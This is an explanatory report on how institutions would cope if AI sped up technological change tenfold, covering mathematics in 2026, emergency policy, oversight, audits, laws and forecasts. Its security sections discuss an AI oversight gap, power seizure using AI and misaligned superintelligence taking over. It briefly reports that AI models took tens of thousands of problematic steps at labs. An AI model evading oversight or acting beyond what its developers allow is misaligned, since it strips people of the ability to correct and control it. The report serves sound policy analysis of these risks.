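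Professional training takes years because people can absorb only so much at a time. If change came ten times faster, a five-year doctorate would span 50 years of change at the ordinary pace, and much of what a student learned at the start would be out of date by the end. Something like this is already happening in places. A doctoral student told the reporter Peter Hall that the way he did research had nothing in common with how he had done it two months earlier. A researcher in the same article worried that the work AI can take over is the work she would normally give to graduate students. If so, faster change would also remove the tasks on which people train.

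Budgets and statistics would fall behind too. American federal agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the financial year begins, so they spend the last of the money 30 months after they started planning. If change were ten times faster, those 30 months would contain 25 years of ordinary change. The government publishes its first estimate of national output about a month after each quarter ends, when the middle of the quarter is two and a half months in the past. That delay would be equivalent to about two years if change were ten times faster, and 21 years if it were a hundred times faster. But these delays are easier to fix than the others. Statisticians can already follow card payments day by day, and legislatures can vote extra money in a week when they agree it is needed.

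### How mathematics coped in 2026

Mathematics in 2026 is the closest we have to a real test of how an institution copes with a sudden rise in AI capability. Its journals, doctoral programmes and hiring committees developed at a time when people produced proofs slowly. According to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), language models can now generate a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

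Mathematicians took up AI tools quickly. The share of new math papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Epoch AI). In August, 6% of new papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use, so actual use may have grown more slowly than acknowledgements.

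A hand count suggests the published figures are still too low. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening all 152 new papers in two fields of mathematics over five days in mid-September.

| What the paper disclosed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No statement about AI | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 5.3% |
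| No AI used | 3.9% |

De Bie wrote to each paper's authors to ask for an AI statement and had received 33 replies, several promising to add one. A profession without a central authority changes its habits through individual requests like these, but the work was so laborious that De Bie stopped after one week instead of the planned two. Publishers can change the rules for everyone at once. Springer told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of the year. That is quick for a large publisher, but it is about eight months after April, and the share of papers acknowledging AI had already risen sixfold in the first four months of the year.

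Disclosing the use of AI is easier than checking the papers it helps produce. As part of a series of essays on what happens when papers become easy to write but remain hard to referee, Kretschmer (2026) urges journals in *On AI Disclosures* to require detailed statements. Scientific American reports that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can check.

Computers can do some of the checking, but not the understanding. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and announced it in a four-page note. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the proof itself is an archive of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

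Mathematicians also had to decide what they thought about all this, and they took longer when they consulted more people. Sixteen researchers from 15 universities spent several months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June. It warned that results announced in press releases and blog posts without a proper paper are hard to evaluate. Three months later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, wrote their own declaration in about a week. They published it three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field.

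The medallists could move that fast because they consulted almost nobody else. Introducing the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) regretted that there had been no time for a process like the one at Leiden, but said the signatories thought the matter too urgent to wait. Faster change had left them less time to decide, so they gave up wider consultation.

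In their declaration, the medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value a solution mainly as a sign of new understanding. Turning a proof into something a student can learn takes years of talks, discussion and simplification, and the medallists fear that a flood of results would leave nobody to do that work. Informed opinion was changing about as quickly as the technology. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

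More than 7,000 people signed within a week. But Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicts that the objections will not age well. Nguyen points out that mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof before, for example when they came to accept proofs by computer and the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully take in. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI proofs can't become part of mathematics, but a weaker one to the complaint about pace, because mathematicians had decades to absorb that classification.

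The dispute over credit shows how an old rule can be inadequate for a case its makers did not foresee. Most academic publishers hold that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. That rule was enough while AI only helped with papers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a proof on a distance problem posed by Paul Erdős and listed only "OpenAI" as the author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the whole company had achieved the result and that it would be wrong to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof.

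The blog Computational Complexity accepts this for that paper, then considers harder cases. In one, two people write a paper together by email, and one turns out to have pasted the other's messages into ChatGPT and sent back the replies. The blog would remove that person's name but finds it strange for the other to sign alone. The Leiden text reserves authorship for humans, and some mathematicians refused to sign it for that reason. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the rule as a political position and denies that it follows from what "author" means. If that is right, mathematicians can't settle the dispute by analysing definitions and have to reach an agreement, which takes time.

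Some plans were corrected quickly. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in which 100 teams would use AI to attack unsolved problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching sum from OpenAI. About two thousand mathematicians signed a letter against it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Tao and a Caltech professor got the two sides talking, and by late September they had agreed on a different event without either company. Teams would spend 40 hours looking for better proofs of old results. The organisers deliberately restored a slower stage, in which some teams would spend two months writing up their proofs with mentors.

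Larger bodies responded too. Torres (2026), in *No. 031* of a newsletter on AI and science, reports that in October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt. Anthropic and OpenAI are paying part of the cost, so two companies that sell AI tools are helping to fund the discussion of how mathematicians should use them. A field that needs money and expertise quickly may have few other sources.

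Hiring and training will take longer to change. Committees have judged young mathematicians largely by their papers, which are much weaker evidence of ability if a model can write one in an hour. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to rely more on talks, oral examinations and long mathematical conversations. That seems sensible, but it takes far more of senior mathematicians' time for each candidate, when they also have more papers to referee.

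All this strain came from an acceleration that was probably well short of tenfold. The pace of progress on Ben Green's list of open problems had roughly doubled by the summer. But mathematics is unusually exposed, since its researchers need no laboratories, and it has no governing body that can issue rules. Its mistakes also do less harm. Unlike a new weapon or an untested drug, a proof does no harm while it waits for someone to understand it.

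### Public bodies in an emergency

The Covid pandemic provides the strongest evidence that institutions can move quickly. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine 11 months later. Vaccines usually take around ten years to develop, and the previous record, for mumps, was about four. So companies and public bodies sped up the work roughly tenfold for one product.

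Governments, companies and regulators sped up the vaccines mostly by doing steps at the same time that they would normally do in sequence. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped the stages of their trials, and regulators reviewed the data as they arrived. They were also lucky that the virus spread fast, because this meant trials could show sooner whether a vaccine worked. Scientists had also been working on the underlying technology for years.

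Even during the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator kept to some of its ordinary timetable. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that it held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. They suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' notice may have been part of the reason. Britain's regulator authorised the same vaccine eight days before the American committee met. The American government left this avoidable delay in place even though everyone involved knew that thousands of people were dying of Covid every day. If change came ten times faster, a month's delay would span ten months of change at the ordinary pace.

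Legislatures can also act quickly. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. Investigators later found that fraud was widespread in its loan programme, partly because officials had dropped safeguards to pay people quickly. Most voters would probably accept that trade-off in a pandemic, but it would be a bad approach to use for every law.

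Institutions reach emergency speed by putting other work aside. Regulators could give the Covid vaccines their full attention because other applications could wait. If a century of change were compressed into a decade, a new kind of weapon, a collapse in some profession and a promising but dangerous medical treatment might all need attention in the same month, and a government couldn't put all of them first. The pandemic showed how fast institutions can handle one urgent task, but nobody has seen them handle dozens at that speed for years.

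### AI advisers and longer hours

If AI speeds up research, it could also speed up government. Officials could use AI to read ten thousand public comments overnight, draft several versions of a regulation and estimate the effects of each. They would then spend their time choosing between options instead of preparing them.

How much AI can speed up regulation depends on how much of the time goes on analysis and drafting. Suppose a regulation takes two years, with 14 months for analysis and drafting and ten for consultation, negotiation and voting. If AI reduced the first part to nothing, the regulation would still take ten months, a speed-up of 2.4 times. If technology were advancing at ten times its ordinary pace, about eight years' worth of ordinary change would still take place while officials made the rule, down from 20.

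MacAskill also expects governments to start using AI advice later than companies do. He told 80,000 Hours that private firms might move quite quickly from human to AI management, while governments have stricter rules on data privacy and purchasing. Voters choose representatives to govern them and may not accept decisions made by a model as legitimate. Companies would then benefit from fast advice first, and the officials who regulate them would fall further behind.

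The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Congress could sit around the clock. A week has 168 hours, about four times a normal working week, so even nonstop sessions would fall well short of a tenfold increase in working time. Members would also have to work in shifts and vote on matters that colleagues had debated without them. MacAskill thought this would not come close to what was needed, and he and Wiblin both doubted that Congress would agree to it in time. He also considered a government with ten or a hundred times as many people making political decisions, mostly by supervising AI, but did not expect that to happen either.

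AI might help governments reach agreement faster. If two hostile governments could use a model to find a deal that both preferred to their present position, they could save months of bargaining. But both would have to trust the model, or each would need its own. That trust usually comes from a record of good advice, which takes time to build, so the work would have to start before the decade of rapid change.

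### How much time slow adoption leaves

Laws and courts mostly deal with technology that people use, so a legislature doesn't need a policy on household robots as soon as someone builds a good one. People may adopt technology much more slowly than laboratories invent it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, institutions will have far more time than the tables above suggest.

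Institutions have also coped with very fast economic change before. MacAskill guesses that growth of about 10% a year would be a good rate, and Wiblin compares it to China's growth at its peak. At that rate, output rises 2.6-fold in a decade, not so far below the 3.5-fold rise in productivity that a century in a decade would bring. But China was largely adopting technologies and rules that richer countries had already tried, while a world at the frontier would have no such example to copy.

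Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. About four in five adults still don't use it that often, which supports the case for slow adoption. But the share more than doubled in five months, less time than many public bodies need to complete a consultation. Chatbots run on phones that people already own, so robots and new medicines would surely take longer to spread.

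Slow adoption gives no protection against technologies that matter as soon as one government or group has them. The United States changed world politics with two atomic bombs in 1945.

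## Security, checks on power, and proposed preparations

Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could give someone a dangerous technology before anyone else has a defence against it, that people could lose the ability to oversee AI research, and that a small lead in AI could grow until the usual checks on governments and companies stop working. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that the authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, so the warning comes partly from inside the industry.

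### Threats that outrun physical defences

In computer security, attackers and defenders both work mostly with software, so AI could speed up both. A system that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal exploit it or the developer repair it. Defenders may still be slower, because a hospital or water company has to test and install the repair.

Attackers have a larger advantage in biology. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each recipient. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome, so instant design would have saved less than 1% of the 11 months before authorisation. Delay is harmful because infections compound. If cases double every week, there will be 16 times as many after a four-week delay.

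The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. Models that could help someone make a biological weapon might arrive before developers know how to prevent misuse. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that the order could be favourable if AI first became good at predicting when and how attackers would strike. But they suspect that safety research will be harder to speed up than capability research, because progress in safety is harder to measure.

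Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the danger might be smaller than this suggests. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. New technologies also need experiments and specialised materials, which slows attackers too. For example, a government that designed a better missile in a day would still have to build it. The mismatch between attack and defence is therefore most worrying for threats that spread by themselves, and much less so for weapons that need factories.

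### Losing the ability to oversee AI research

To oversee research, people must be able to understand and correct it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. If a company's staff can properly check 1,000 pieces of AI research work a day and AI produces 10,000, 9,000 go unchecked. Even tools that make the staff five times as fast would leave half unchecked. Each piece may also matter more when progress is fast, because a decision to train the next model could bring a much larger jump in capability.

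Expertise could shrink at the same time. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who might notice them. Chan and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to use AI to oversee other AI reliably. An undetected flaw in one model could then carry over into the models it helps build.

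Automation could also make oversight easier. AI systems leave far more complete records of their work than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Researchers freed from routine work could spend the time on oversight, but a company under competitive pressure could instead have them work on making its models more capable.

Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the models carried out.

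### When a small lead becomes decisive

Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain someone only if that person can't vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre them. Accelerating progress could upset this balance even if the time gap between competitors stays the same. Suppose one company follows the 17-month course that Chan and colleagues calculated for fully automated research, and a rival follows it three months later. The leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's early on, and 16 times as good by the end of the leader's 17 months.

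A state with a lead in AI might turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. That prospect could tempt a rival to attack or threaten first. Within a country, officials with secret access to stronger AI could use it to manipulate the legislators and judges who are supposed to restrain them. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and some may refuse. In the longer run, a government that automated its army and civil service would need fewer people's cooperation.

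Chan and colleagues accept that capabilities may spread quickly enough to preserve these checks. They cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If AI progress became ten times faster and imitators still took four months to catch up, that lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. The spread of AI would therefore preserve the checks only if imitators sped up as well.

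AI could also strengthen defence more than attack, which would make a lead in AI less dangerous. Scholars disagree about whether nuclear deterrence has kept the peace, but a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to overpower, even with much better software. Citizens have no such deterrent against their own government, so the danger seems greater within countries than between nuclear powers.

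### Which problems can wait for better AI

A sceptic might say that only alignment is worth working on now. If superintelligent AI turns out to be misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some work can wait. For example, searching for new drugs by hand today may add little if AI will soon search thousands of times faster. But they think early work is needed if a problem will arrive, or the chance to solve it will disappear, before AI can help.

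| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should learn about it now |
| A group using AI to seize power | No | It could happen with AI of middling ability, and the group would then control the better AI |
| AI that distorts public debate | No | It may arrive before AI that can help govern it |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting the precedents now |
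| Who leads governments and AI companies | No | Replacing a leader can take years |
| A deal between rivals to share power | No | The winner would have no reason to agree afterwards |

A power-sharing deal is the clearest example of an opportunity that disappears once one side has won. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and one thinks it has a 20% chance of winning everything. It should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources, because the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last. Likewise, the other country should prefer a guaranteed 80% to an 80% chance of everything. After one country has won, sharing would only mean giving resources away. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that such promises are very hard to make credible. The winner would have to keep its promise when the loser could no longer enforce it.

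AI researchers may lose their influence in a similar way. They can refuse to work for a company or government that behaves recklessly, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that they form a union to do so together. But refusing would have little effect once AI could do their jobs.

Some problems could also be postponed until better AI arrives. For example, countries could agree to temporarily ban sending probes to settle other star systems, which would leave time to work out fair rules with AI's help. Moorhouse and MacAskill expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. The last important one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

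People can also prepare by helping good AI advice arrive sooner and reach more of those who need it. Governments could change the purchasing and privacy rules that keep officials from using the best models, and developers could decide in advance what an AI should do if a president's order conflicts with the constitution. This work would be useful even if events happened in a different order. The sceptic's strategy is riskier because it depends on aligned AI arriving before the problems do and on powerful people taking its advice.

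### Reporting and outside auditors

Governments can't respond to an intelligence explosion they don't know about, and companies use their newest models internally first. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and what incidents involve their internal systems. They also want to know how companies divide their spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing for AI researchers. These figures would improve the estimates of r.

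Companies fear that such reports would leak commercial secrets, and a leak could also help rivals move faster. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments receive some figures confidentially, perhaps only as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies, but they could hide a sharp acceleration at one of them. If one of six equally fast companies doubled its pace and the others didn't change, the industry average would rise by only 17%. It would be better for a government to see each company's figures and publish only the totals.

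Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Better data would help officials avoid such restrictions, but an alarming figure could also prompt them. A company that expects a high automation figure to bring new rules also has a reason to define automation narrowly.

Outside auditors could check the figures. Chan and colleagues suggest placing auditors permanently inside some AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at power stations. Auditors or government bodies could also evaluate models before companies use them internally. Permanent access matters when progress is fast, because a lot can change during a single review. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At ten times today's pace, those 11 weeks would bring as much progress as more than two years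 do now.

Outside audits of AI companies cause delay and create a security risk, because every auditor who can see a company's best methods could leak them. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also hesitate to report bad news, and few people outside the companies have the necessary expertise. Public funding would make auditors less dependent on the companies, although governments would have to compete with those companies for staff.

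### Limits on the pace of progress

Reports and audits only show how fast progress is. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could slow it by making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or by capping how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They call such a cap a "speed limit" in a summary of their paper.

A rule that allowed software quality to double at most once every three months would not affect today's progress, in which a doubling takes about 4.5 months. In the 17-month example, the rule would start to slow progress after about eight months. By the end, software quality would have risen about 32-fold instead of 512-fold.

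Regulators would struggle to measure this because capability has no agreed scale, and a limit based on a test would give companies a reason to score badly on it. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would not cover the improvements in methods that drive the software loop.

A limit would delay medical treatments and other benefits along with the dangers. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed limit by slowing every company except a favoured one, which would worsen the concentration of power the limit was partly meant to prevent. Published criteria and independent courts would help, though the favoured company may get ahead before a court hears the case.

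Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that starting earlier could also reduce the peak speed. If developers find more of the possible software improvements now, fewer will remain when AI takes over the research, so the explosion will be smaller. This strategy is risky because it brings the dangerous period closer and relies on the supply of improvements running out, though estimates of how many remain differ by many orders of magnitude.

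### Agreements between states and emergency plans

A country that limits its own companies may let another country take the lead. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways of verifying an international agreement before they need one. Inspectors could monitor large data centres, and operators could prepare to pause particular kinds of AI research. Smaller steps, such as sharing information about incidents and running war games, could begin without a treaty.

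An agreement about software is much harder to verify than one about missiles. Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips can serve customers or run automated researchers. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, and governments would fear that this access amounted to permission to spy. A country that cheated successfully might also gain a decisive lead. Chan and colleagues want countries to clarify whether and how they would deter others from expanding automated research. Clear warnings could prevent a miscalculation, but a threat to attack a data centre could itself start a conflict.

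Emergency plans cost relatively little and need no foreign cooperation. Governments could decide in advance who would act, and with what powers, if AI caused mass unemployment, an international crisis or a loss of control. Moorhouse and MacAskill propose agreeing on a trigger for action, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because each step in AI progress may otherwise look too small to justify a response. Governments currently lack the reporting they would need to tell when such a trigger had been reached.

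The main fear about emergency plans is that leaders will use the powers for other purposes or refuse to give them up. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades. Expiry dates and approval by the legislature would reduce the risk. Chan and colleagues also want safeguards on how governments use AI, including systems that refuse illegal orders, and AI tools that help citizens and legislators challenge official abuses.

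### What laws and promises require in December 2026

Several existing rules cover parts of the problem, though none was written for an intelligence explosion. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at the most advanced AI developers. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

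| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Covers risks from internal use, but sets no measures of research automation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Sets no measures of research automation |
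| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | The Act focuses on models that companies put on the market |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No penalties, and no date for finishing an audit |

Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or fail to specify what companies should measure. California's SB 53 comes closest to covering this research, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But each company decides what to assess, so the state can't easily compare companies or track trends. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that the Act doesn't cover some purely internal uses of a model, which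 could include using a model only for research within the company.

The RAISE Act shows why incident reports are not enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), companies must report incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A company whose research suddenly became ten times faster would have no such incident to report. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch. The registration rules apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

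The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, equally capable models will need fewer operations, so the limit will cover fewer of them. If methods improve tenfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 next year. The largest companies will probably still train models above the limit, but smaller developers could stay below it and build models as capable as those it covers today.

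President Trump signed an executive order in June that invites companies to give national security agencies early access to their models. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework behind the scheme. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. The objection is understandable, since Chan and colleagues describe officials with privileged access to powerful AI as one of the dangers.

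The White House accord followed on 29 September, signed by Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

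A federal task force to oversee the accord began work in October with a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December it agreed the first deadlines with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
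- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The schedule is quick by government standards but leaves little time for auditing. If a company hires its auditor on the last day of December, the board committee will meet a month later, probably before the auditor has found much. The wording about the committee meeting is also weaker than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to have" the committee meet.

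### Pausing alone and slowing down together

Companies could also choose to slow down. Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) describes a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that criticises the company partly for this decision.

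The argument for dropping a commitment to pause is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. This is a serious argument, and it applies to nearly any cautious step a single company might take. But the commitment was useful because it didn't depend on what rivals did. Without it, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement when it has the most to lose by stopping.

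If companies can't pause alone, they could agree to slow down together, but this may break competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders took part in an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

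Both could be right, because safety work and slowing down raise different legal problems. Companies can usually share test methods or information about incidents without restricting what they sell, and signatories of the White House accord have already committed to meet regularly about safety standards. An agreement to release fewer or weaker models is much closer to what competition law is meant to prevent. Critics fear that companies would use safety as an excuse to limit competition and keep prices high. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

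Guidance would probably be enough for talks about testing, but not for a joint slowdown. A law that imposed the same limit on every American developer would avoid the legal problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement among themselves. It would also remove the fear of losing ground to a domestic rival, though not to a Chinese one.

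## How predictable such a decade would be

Plans like these depend on knowing roughly when a fast decade would start and how fast it would be. Both are hard to predict, because small errors in the estimates grow into large ones, and past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and some of what would happen depends on discoveries not yet made.

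### How small errors grow

In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, the speed of the acceleration depends on d, the difference between λ (the gain from adding researchers) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before. The pace has risen tenfold when doublings take a tenth as long as they did at the start, and the time until then is

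4.5 × (1 − 1/10) / (1 − 2^(−d)) = 4.05 / (1 − 2^(−d)) months

| d | Time until the pace is tenfold | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 18-fold |
| 0.39 (central estimate) | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.2 | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 5 years | ten-billion-fold |
| 0 or below | never | |

The central estimate of 0.39 is the difference between two rough numbers, 1.40 and 1.01. If the true λ is 15% lower and the true β 15% higher, reaching the tenfold pace takes 17 years instead of 17 months. If both errors go the other way, it takes ten months.

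Ho and Whitfill published intervals for r, the ratio of λ to β, so converting them to d requires a value for β. With β at 1.01, their 90% intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning start at about six to eight months and extend to "never". The interval for language models runs from five months to seven years, but correcting for fixed computing power would extend it to "never" as well.

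If software can improve only about 10^12-fold, as Forethought estimates, the pace would never rise tenfold in some of the slow cases, because with d below about 0.08 software would reach its limit first. On these assumptions, the pace would rise tenfold within about six years of full automation or not at all.

The uncertainty is greatest when d is near zero. Lowering d from 0.8 to 0.7 adds one month, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 29 months. Ord finds the same problem in every feedback loop he studies. He warns that it limits what companies' internal tests and regulators can establish, because measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

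Better measurements would narrow the range, but Ord shows that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes that the same equation holds throughout. Suppose a company sees its software quality double five times in 14 months, with each doubling taking 76% as long as the last. If that continues, the pace reaches ten times its starting level about three months later. But if the remaining ideas are much harder to find and d drops to −0.39, the pace falls from almost four times its starting level to about 2.4 times in those three months. The first 14 months of data would be the same in both cases. Weak returns can also mislead, because a new method may strengthen them later. Ord still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion, which seems right, since trends continue more often than they suddenly reverse.

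### How past forecasts turned out

The best-documented test of forecasts in this field is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding by early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median date had already moved back to 2028, and others on the team had later medians. *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one.

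*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same calculation would mean a take-off from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
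|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| The same at the end of 2025 (a survey of forecasters) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies (the same survey) | about half the actual figure | about twice the forecast |

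The forecasters overestimated scores on the coding test and underestimated revenue, so the same person could be too optimistic about AI on one measure and too pessimistic on another in the same year. A forecast's measured accuracy can also depend on which version of it is checked. METR's time horizon (for 80% success) grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by one forecast's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on that forecast's published graph, which contained an error.

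Other forecasts of fast progress have failed or probably will. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that the 50% time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. It didn't, and progress that year was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that a chance of about 6%. The deadline is now close and the prediction will probably fail, though perhaps by much less than most experts would have guessed when Anthropic made it.

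The larger forecasting errors in 2026 underestimated progress. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list from 2025, says that AI will not outperform most coders or substantially speed up software projects. One of its examples, that nobody will make a 2025-quality game in a month by July 2027, is still unresolved. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models matched or beat skilled people on most well-defined coding tasks, so the broader claim looks weak.

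The AI Futures Project has moved its own dates both earlier and later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given that less than a 4% chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, whereas in February they had graded it as behind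 schedule.

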